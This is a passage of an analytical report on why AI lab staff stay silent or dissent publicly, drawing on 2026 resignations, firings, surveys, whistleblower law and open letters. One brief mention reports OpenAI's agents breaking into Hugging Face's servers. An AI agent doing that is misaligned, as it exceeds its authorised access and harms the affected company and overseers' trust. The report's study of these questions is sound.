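| 4. Worse rivals would gain | Customers go to equally careful labs, or new rules slow everyone down | She has no access to rivals' sales and hiring records |
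| 5. The harm would outweigh the good | Past criticism led labs to fix serious problems | If everyone stays silent, nobody learns what criticism would have achieved |

Insiders know whether their own lab ran its tests, and people who have worked at two labs can compare them. But the argument depends mainly on what rivals are doing, which can be hard to find out. During the Manhattan Project, Rotblat could not investigate the German programme himself and had to rely on information that came through the leaders of the project he was thinking of leaving.

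The fifth premise is the hardest to settle, because a small change in the estimates can reverse the answer. Suppose a catastrophe is one percentage point more likely if a careless lab leads than if a careful one does. If the researcher's criticism makes the careless lab 5 percentage points more likely to take the lead, it raises the risk of catastrophe by 5 in 10,000. Suppose it also has a one in ten chance of making her lab finish the tests, which would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. That chance lowers the risk by an average of 2 in 10,000, less than the criticism adds, so she should keep quiet. But if her criticism makes the careless lab only 1 percentage point more likely to lead, it adds just 1 in 10,000, and she should speak. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. One employee's article probably has little effect on which lab leads, but it may have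 little effect on a lab's testing either.

A more basic objection is that staff at every lab can use the same argument. If people at five labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four groups are wrong. If they all keep quiet, outsiders lose one of the best ways to find out which group is right. Silence also makes a lab that is more careful than its competitors less likely to stay that way. Labs may be careful partly because their leaders know that staff would object publicly if the lab became careless. Once leaders learn that staff will excuse anything short of what the worst competitor does, they have less reason to do much better than that competitor.

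An employee who relies on this argument, like one who is saving her influence for later, should be able to say what would make her speak, such as a broken promise by her lab or a discovery about its rivals. Rotblat had such a condition, but several of his colleagues seem to have found a new reason to continue when the first no longer applied.

Her behaviour inside the lab is another test of whether rivals are why she stays quiet in public. A private objection gives rivals nothing to exploit, so if they were her only reason, she would still argue hard with her managers, and perhaps report confidentially to a regulator. If she does neither, rivals are not the main reason for her silence.

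Even when she speaks publicly, she can limit how much this helps worse labs. She can describe the missing tests precisely, acknowledge what her lab does better than others, and ask for a rule that would bind every lab.

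## Who at AI labs has criticized their employer in public, and what kept others quiet?

In 2026, at least five people publicly criticized their AI lab as they left or soon afterwards. In one case, two senior colleagues who still worked at the lab confirmed part of what the critic said. These cases give some idea of what critics try first and how they talk about their lab, but they are much weaker evidence about the thousands of employees who said nothing.

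### Criticism on the way out

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values), was an early public critic of the company. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for a long time before reaching a breaking point. He made his criticism public only after resigning in May 2024, when he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

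Two more researchers left in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter to his colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, both in himself and in the organization, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so his letter is at most mild public dissent.

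According to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI since 2024, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's advertising plans. She thought the plans were incompatible with safe AI that serves its users.

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilization. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superhuman AI first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, OpenAI's staff keep working because they don't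 see the danger clearly, while Anthropic's staff see it and think the mission justifies the risk.

In October, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. One of the company's longest-serving employees, he had led transparency work on the safety team, helped draft the rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they emerge was no longer safe, and that AI needed safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). A spokesperson replied that OpenAI does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down.

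Robinson praised the people he was criticizing: "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He blamed the constant sprint from one launch to the next. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he wrote that this left staff too busy to consider major changes, and he concluded that pressure for safety had to come from outside. Yet on September 10 he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency, so he may have lost hope quickly or wanted the work to continue without him.

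### Two who backed a critic and stayed

After Coxon's post, two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly agreed with parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

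It is debatable whether this was public dissent, because most of what they said was about the technology or the whole industry. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan did concern his own employer, but it described a hard scientific problem more than misconduct. In the remarks that Nolan reports, neither man repeated Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Still, both made statements under their own names that would alarm many customers and investors, and neither had resigned first.

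Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is compatible with Kennedy's finding that higher-ranking federal employees saw less wrongdoing, because being worried about AI is different from thinking your employer is doing wrong. A senior researcher can believe that AI may kill everyone and also that her lab is handling the danger as well as anyone could, in which case her concern gives her a reason to defend the lab.

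Seniority may not have caused the concern. Anthropic's early recruits may have joined because they were worried about AI, and they have had the most time to be promoted. Marks was also relying on his impression of his colleagues rather than a survey. But if he is right, ignorance of the danger can't explain why senior staff rarely criticize their own lab.

### Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner's case shows more about senior people, because he spent months trying to get them to act. He was one of hundreds of research scientists at Google DeepMind. The story comes mostly from the account he published after leaving. The press also reported on the petition, the court brief and the contract, but outsiders can't check what he says about private conversations. He describes those conversations only briefly and tells readers to weigh them accordingly.

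Turner first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January 2026. He doubted that Google would care if 100 research engineers quit, but thought it might care about losing a star. He turned to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, who had criticized the immigration agency in public. Dean suggested that Turner email the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with him.

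Then a dispute between a rival lab, Anthropic, and the Pentagon changed the campaign. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which could make it lose customers among military contractors. Anthropic refused, received the designation and sued. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a California court found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law.

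Turner feared that Google would accept what Anthropic had refused. On February 26 he urged colleagues in an internal discussion channel to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 reacted with a heart. He contacted them privately, and within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same red lines. They also wrote that they loved working at Google and wanted to be proud of their work. Under Packer's model, committed members would object this way, by appealing to what is good for the group.

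The petition was meant to show Dean that he would have support if he confronted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Several senior employees had also signalled that they would take a firm stand if Dean did. But Turner's plan relied on Dean alone, because Turner thought Google could break up a larger group by offering some members retention bonuses.

In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, as did Turner and other DeepMind staff. The New York Times later reported that the Google employees' signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. Dean had sided with a competitor in court while Google stayed silent, though he was not criticizing Google itself.

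Meanwhile, Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. It would have required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-person body to review military contracts. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would list the times they had. At lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

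On April 1 Turner took the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer at first. One later sent him to subordinates, who liked the proposal but told him to expect no answer for months. In late April, the press reported that Google had signed a deal allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

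Turner resigned. On his last day he pointed out in the internal channel that Hassabis had said DeepMind's principles were unchanged, although Google had removed its bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025. Many colleagues wrote that they were disappointed too. Turner knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

Throughout the campaign, Turner refused to talk to reporters, even off the record. He wanted to change Google from the inside and to do right by people like Dean. He went public only after he had failed, when silence could no longer help him influence the deal.

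Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had all signed a 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks those who stayed should quit, explain how staying fits the pledge, or admit they no longer hold it. He suspects Dean never threatened to resign, since otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. But Dean could have threatened to resign and still failed to get a limit. He may have held back to preserve his influence, which Thomson called the effectiveness trap, or he may think selling general-purpose AI to the military is compatible with the pledge. Turner gives almost no details of what Dean told him.

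Hassabis has explained part of his reasoning in public. He told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. In a book about DeepMind, he said he had once tried to negotiate safeguards that did not depend on trusting Google. After that failed, he chose to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would have a say when a safety issue came up. Turner replies that this influence did not produce a single binding limit in the Pentagon contract. But he also reports that in February Google dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop technology for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which suggests that objections inside Google can sometimes succeed.

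Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, was one of the people who disappointed Turner most. He told a conference in Paris that his organization would probably poll its members on supporting Anthropic. According to Turner, the organization never held the poll or made a statement, and one reason it gave was that Anthropic had already refused to back down. Russell did not work for Google, so he had no job there to lose and no colleagues there to betray. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. If so, some lab staff who seem to keep quiet out of loyalty may instead be afraid of the administration.

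### How the cases compare

| Critic | Position | Objected inside first? | Spoke before or after resigning? | On loyalty or mission | Colleagues' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Team leader | Unclear | On leaving | Values are hard to live by, at the lab and elsewhere | Unclear |
| Hitzig | Research scientist | Unclear | On leaving | Advertising conflicts with serving users | Unclear |
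| Turner | Research scientist | Yes, for about three months | Afterwards | Leaders broke their pledges | Many supported him inside, but he knew of only one other who quit |
| Coxon | Researcher | Unclear | On leaving | Belief in being the most responsible lab drives the race | Two senior colleagues backed some claims |
| Robinson | Led safety transparency work | Worked on safety rules and reports | On leaving | Colleagues mean well, but the culture is careless | Unclear |
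| Hubinger and Marks | Team leaders | Unclear | Still employed | The danger is real and nobody can yet control it | Unclear |

None of the five who left had published their criticism while still employed. Leaving removes the risk of dismissal, but it also ends a person's influence inside the organization and weakens their attachment to it, so the timing is equally consistent with several explanations for why they hadn't published earlier.

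The tone of the criticism is a little more informative. Turner tried to treat Dean fairly while campaigning, and Robinson praised his colleagues. Robinson had already resigned, so fear of dismissal can't explain his kindness. He may still have felt loyal to his colleagues, or he may have thought a polite essay would persuade more readers.

Little is known from these cases about how colleagues reacted, so they don't show whether lab staff punish members who criticize the group in front of outsiders, as the experiments by Hornsey and colleagues would suggest. Many strangers on the technology forum Hacker News attacked Robinson's motives, and some users of X wanted every departing critic to disclose their shares, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Others replied that such attacks would only silence more people.

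### Why the critics can't explain the silence

To learn why employees stay quiet, a journalist has to interview some who did, not only the public critics. Suppose 200 employees think a release is wrong, and half of them object internally without success. Four of the 200 later criticize the lab in public, all from the half who had objected. A journalist who interviews only those four may conclude that a failed internal objection makes people speak out, even though 96 others had the same experience and said nothing in public.

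If a manager fixes a problem that an employee raised internally, the employee has no reason to resign over it, and outsiders may never hear about it. Public cases therefore make internal objection look more futile than it is. They probably also over-represent people with impressive job titles, since newspapers are more likely to cover the head of a safety team than an engineer who leaves quietly.

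Critics' theories about their colleagues have a related weakness. Coxon has worked with the people he describes, so his account has some value, but he is explaining their choices while defending his own. To find out why some employees speak up and others don't, researchers would have to measure loyalty, fear and concern in a whole group of employees, then see who objects and to whom.

### What surveys of AI workers measured

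Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

The figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, published on its blog. Readers would need to know how many respondents worked at the big labs, how Movchan found them and who paid for the survey before applying the figure to those labs. "AI workers" could include a researcher at OpenAI or someone who sells chatbots. The question also covers ordinary accuracy problems as well as safety, so a person who said nothing about a wrong number in a product demonstration would count as silent.

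Even with a perfect sample, the survey could not show whether fear or loyalty matters more, because it counted silence only when speaking up felt professionally risky. An engineer who kept quiet to protect her team would have to answer no unless she also felt at risk. The survey was also limited to meetings, so it provides no direct evidence about public criticism.

Workers surveyed by Dungan and colleagues expected fear to influence a colleague's decision more than loyalty would, but loyalty was the better predictor. Employees may likewise overestimate the role of fear when they explain their own silence.

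A better survey may be coming from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous questionnaire for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, ways of disclosing concerns, and how companies evaluate them. AIWI has said it will publish a report.

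This survey is aimed at the right people, but protecting their privacy makes it less accurate. AIWI doesn't track who answers, so it checks that respondents work at a lab by asking about details only insiders should know. Angry or worried staff are also more likely to spend 15 minutes on such a questionnaire, and the most frightened may not risk answering. The results will be more useful for comparing barriers than for estimating how many employees are silent. Adding Mael and Ashforth's six statements would let researchers see whether employees who identify with their lab report different barriers.

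Other evidence suggests that worry about safety is widespread inside labs. In March 2024, Perrigo reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* on a study commissioned by the US government, whose co-author said workers' level of concern was hard to overstate. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

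Nobody knows how many people "many" refers to. But staff who voice such fears anonymously clearly disagree with some of what their employer is doing, and they are willing to let outsiders know even though the story may hurt the company. They avoid being identified, either because they are afraid or because they don't want their colleagues to know who talked.

### Testing the explanations

A researcher who says nothing in public about an early release might be afraid, bound by confidentiality, in agreement with the decision, hoping to have influence, or loyal. Each reason would produce a somewhat different pattern of silence.

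| Main reason for her silence | Does she object inside? | Would anonymity help her speak? | Would resigning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of dismissal | Only if it seems safe | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of confidentiality | Yes | Only if she is willing to break it | No, because the duty usually continues |
| Agreement with the lab | No | No | No |
| Hope of influence | Yes | Yes, if nobody suspects her | Yes |
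| Loyalty | Yes | A little, since her colleagues wouldn't know | Perhaps, as the tie weakens |

**Fear of dismissal.** *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. The company said the three safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

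Korbak was a contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. It is an opinion piece by three critics of the labs, Koch, Turner and Amber Scorah. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations.

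OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thought OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information justified such a drastic step, 凤凰网 reported.

The firings could frighten other staff whichever account is true. Employees will be more careful with evaluators if they believe OpenAI fired Korbak for ordinary contact with one. Those who accept OpenAI's account still don't know exactly which exchange was unacceptable. The three fired researchers worried that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged people from speaking freely.

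Fear probably explains part of the silence, but not all of it. Google did not fire Turner after he petitioned one executive and cold-messaged another, and Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly under their own names. Turner admits that he was often scared, but he still organized inside Google, and he says he avoided reporters because he wanted to work from within and be fair to Dean.

Confidentiality duties limit what lab staff can lawfully publish, and a critic who breaches them may lose a lawsuit and undermine a good argument. This helps explain why public criticism is often general. Robinson relied partly on failures that OpenAI had already disclosed, and he didn't need a secret document to call its culture careless. Coxon didn't need one to call two companies irresponsible. Confidentiality is therefore a poor explanation for why someone would express no public opinion of her lab at all. Agreements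 not to criticize a former employer can restrict opinions too, as Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI over his equity showed.

Many employees may have kept quiet because they don't think their lab is doing anything terrible. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers and found that most were mainly worried about everyday uses of AI rather than catastrophe. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in 10.6% of answers. But these were AI researchers in general, and people who choose to work at a lab founded to prevent disaster are unlikely to be typical of them.

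An employee could share Hubinger's estimate of the danger, dislike the pace of development, and still approve of everything her own team does. The July letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees asked for tools to slow automated AI development is evidence of concern about the industry, but we can't tell from it how many of them thought their own employer was in the wrong.

**The hope of influence** fits the best-documented cases well. Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders until he reached a breaking point. Turner thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed. Robinson came to believe that change had to come from outside. All three went public after they had stopped expecting to change things from inside. Hope also explains why a worried employee might keep quiet even if she isn't afraid; she may think she can achieve more by persuading her manager than by talking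 to a newspaper.

This evidence is limited because people who resign tend to say they tried everything before leaving, which is a respectable account of almost any resignation. It also leaves out employees who gave up hope long ago but stayed and kept quiet, because they have not published their accounts.

Loyalty is the hardest explanation to isolate, because nobody has measured how strongly lab staff identify with their employers. Loyal employees would tend to argue internally and treat colleagues kindly afterwards, and there is some of both in these cases. But people could also argue internally because they hope to have influence, and be kind out of ordinary good manners. The evidence that loyalty keeps employees quiet is so far stronger for employees in general than for those at AI labs.

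### What laws and policies can change

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects lab employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against these employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

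The audiences on that list are all officials or insiders, so the act would not have protected Robinson if he had published his essay in The Atlantic while still employed. Coxon worked on training research, so the act might not have covered him at all. Hitzig's complaint was about advertising, and Turner's was about a contract that was apparently legal. Even METR is a private nonprofit, not a public authority, so on the researchers' own account it is doubtful that this provision covers what they told METR.

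Securities law gives staff another route, because US rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nolan notes that labs that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks in a prospectus. An employee who knew that her lab had misdescribed a safety problem to investors could therefore report it to the SEC. She would have no such case if the prospectus accurately described a reckless policy.

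Companies can let employees speak more freely than the law requires. OpenAI's published policy for raising concerns prohibits retaliation, but this doesn't help much when the company and an employee disagree about why the employee was dismissed. A clearer rule would state in advance what staff may tell an outside evaluator and let someone other than their manager decide disputed cases. This would reduce both the fear of retaliation and the uncertainty about what is confidential.

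A reporting channel that must respond could also help people who doubt that speaking up works, provided the responses sometimes lead to changes. Loyalty is harder for laws and policies to change, but employees may feel less like traitors for going to a regulator or an evaluator if their lab tells them it is part of the job. No law or policy will get employees to report a release they think was right.

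## Do open letters signed by hundreds of AI lab staff count as dissent?

AI lab staff rarely criticize their employer under their own names, yet hundreds sign open letters about AI. Whether a letter is dissent depends on what the signers want and from whom. In July 2026, more than 1,000 lab employees signed a statement that two of their employers endorsed the same day. Three months earlier, more than 600 Google employees had asked their chief executive to turn down classified military work, and Google went ahead with it.

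### Letters aimed at employers

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns. They asked the companies to stop banning or punishing criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked the companies to protect people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

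Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees to do so. The other four worked at OpenAI, the main target of the group's complaints in the press. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the group's charges thin and suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

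"We Will Not Be Divided" followed in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, staff called on the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "continue to refuse" to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The word "continue" made the letter easier for a loyal employee to sign, because it implied that both companies were still in the right. The letter blamed the Pentagon for trying to divide them.

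Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 Google employees had signed by February 27. Engadget counted over 450 signatures soon afterwards, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half the signers were anonymous. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by March 10. OpenAI meanwhile made its own deal with the Pentagon. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so an OpenAI employee could sign and still believe her company was meeting the letter's demands.

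The April 27 letter was much more direct. More than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a deal the company was negotiating, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wanted Google to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google could not see how the military was using its AI, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) adds that they asked Google to disclose its existing military contracts and create an ethics board that included employees.

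The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About two-thirds agreed to be named, and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The letter was addressed to Pichai, but the organizers also gave it to Bloomberg, which reported on it in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Outsiders read it the day he received it, so the signers who gave their names were dissenting publicly.

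The protest did not work. The next day Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's military work in an internal memo (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

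### A statement the boss had signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on July 28, asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to do AI research. It warned that such automation could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the letter did not ask any company to slow down now.

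Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other co-founders signed the statement. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, published the same day, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed it. On July 29, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

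The number of signatures grew from 1,134 on July 28 to 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) counted them in *Open letters about AI development*.

An engineer at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. She accused no colleague of wrongdoing and gave outsiders no new reason to think badly of her lab. She also didn't have to worry about helping a less careful rival, because the tools she asked for were meant to slow everyone. Identification, status and mission attachment can all discourage people from criticizing their employer, but none gave her a reason not to sign. Staff can even act collectively to defend a boss, as most of OpenAI's did in November 2023 when they threatened to quit unless Altman returned.

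A demand that Anthropic slow down by itself would have been a harder test of loyalty. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signers' companies "could just stop", The Next Web reported. The signers answered that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Whether or not this is right, it spares every lab much of the criticism, since each can blame competition.

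The number of signatures on a letter depends partly on how little it asks people to say, and this letter's mild wording helped to attract them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises the drafters for asking only for preparation, for writing "pace" instead of "pause", and for leaving out the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the statement was still "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers.

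People with very different opinions of their employer could accept this wording. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list of signatories, saved on the day it appeared. The list includes both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who later accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. David Robinson signed before he left OpenAI, as did the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October.

Some signers said more in personal comments that accompanied the list. Most of these comments were about the industry or the technology, but Swante Scholz, a Google employee, went well beyond the statement and criticized the company, writing, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely.

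Meta engineers who signed were publicly taking a different line from their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whereas Anthropic engineers who signed the same words were following theirs. On the day Meta's chief AI scientist signed, Zuckerberg said that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### Making concern ordinary

Signing a statement may make later dissent easier, even when signing carries little risk. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. "We Will Not Be Divided" had a similar aim. It says the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

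Suppose an engineer thinks her lab is moving too fast but assumes her colleagues would find it disloyal to say so. When she sees that hundreds of them and her chief executive have signed an open letter expressing the same concern, she learns that she can raise it at lunch without becoming an outcast. The letter helps her much less if she wants to say that the lab should not release its new model on Thursday, because signing it did not mean agreeing to that.

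If executives have signed a warning about losing control of AI, however, an employee can quote it back to them and ask them to live up to it. Such a warning gives staff the kind of standard that, in Packer's model, prompts committed members to object.

It is too early to say whether this happens. Coxon and Robinson criticized their employers within three months of signing, but they may have signed because they were already unhappy. Concern about AI was also fairly common among lab leaders before 2026. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Time reported.

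### How well the letters fit

If loyalty, status and mission suppress public criticism, open letters should get many signatures, mostly with names, when employers and staff agree, while letters that criticize the employer should get few signatures or many anonymous ones.

| Letter | Asked of | Signatures | Named | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | AI companies | 13 (June 4, 2024) | 7, of whom 1 was a current employee | OpenAI welcomed debate and defended its record |
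| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Over 450 in an early count, nearly 900 by March 10, 2026 | About half in the early count, all current employees | OpenAI, and later Google, made deals with the Pentagon |
| Google staff's letter on classified work | Google's chief executive | Over 600 (April 27, 2026) | About two-thirds, all writing as employees | Google defended its military work and went ahead |
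| *Pacing the Frontier* | US government | 1,134 (July 28, 2026), 1,324 by August 2 | 867 of the first 1,134, writing as employees | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours |

OpenAI fits the prediction well. The four current employees who signed in 2024 all did so anonymously. About 100 employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to The Next Web, and 330 had signed the July statement by the end of its first day, most of them by name. But OpenAI was also much smaller in 2024, and its staff then had good reason to worry about legal agreements.

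Google is an exception, because its staff were more willing to sign a letter opposing their own chief executive's plans than one that asked nothing of Google. About 800 Google employees signed in February and more than 600 in April, but only 191 had signed the July statement by the end of its first day. Even if all 190 people who signed over the next five days had worked at Google, Google's total would have been 381.

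One reason may be that Google staff thought they could influence the decision the April letter addressed. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The April letter also came from Google's own staff, including people in its cloud business and other divisions. Whatever the reason, loyalty did not stop hundreds of people, some of them senior, from opposing their employer in a letter that reached the press.

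It is hard to infer why signers stay anonymous. If people hide their names mainly because their employer disapproves, anonymous signatures on the July statement should have been most common at companies that did not support it. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gives the responses of Meta and Google, and the signers can be compared using akrolsmir's copy of the list.

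| Company | Its response | Signers on July 28 | Anonymous signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed the statement | 330 | About 58 (18%) |
| Meta | Declined to comment | 62 | About 11 (18%) |
| Anthropic | Endorsed it, and its chief executive signed | 533 | About 128 (24%) |
| Google | Did not immediately respond | 191 | About 67 (35%) |

Signers at companies that approved of the letter were not more likely to give their names. Anthropic's staff hid their names more often than Meta's, although Meta's chief executive had just attacked this kind of warning. Some anonymous signers may have signed before they knew what their company would say, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse online. In April, when the target was Google itself, the Google signers who hid their names said they feared retaliation. About the same share of Google's signers hid their names this time, although there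 was much less to retaliate against.

Anonymous signatures are also better evidence of fear than of loyalty. Someone who wants to protect Google's reputation has little reason to sign a letter that embarrasses it, even anonymously. In 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning that their company's approach to AI would do great damage. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the signers were unnamed. They were evidently willing to criticize their employer in public if it could not identify them.

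Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, took the greater risk. She signed the April letter and, while still employed, told Bloomberg that managers were mostly asking worried staff to trust them. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October over Google's military contracts. She then told the BBC that people at Google felt watched and feared retaliation and harm to their careers (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

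Liguori also said she had felt ashamed to work at Google. People are seldom ashamed of a company they don't care about, so she may have objected partly because she identified with it. She told the BBC that she was not supposed to criticize Google for the rest of her life, but that she did not consider stating facts to be criticism.

### The people who did not sign

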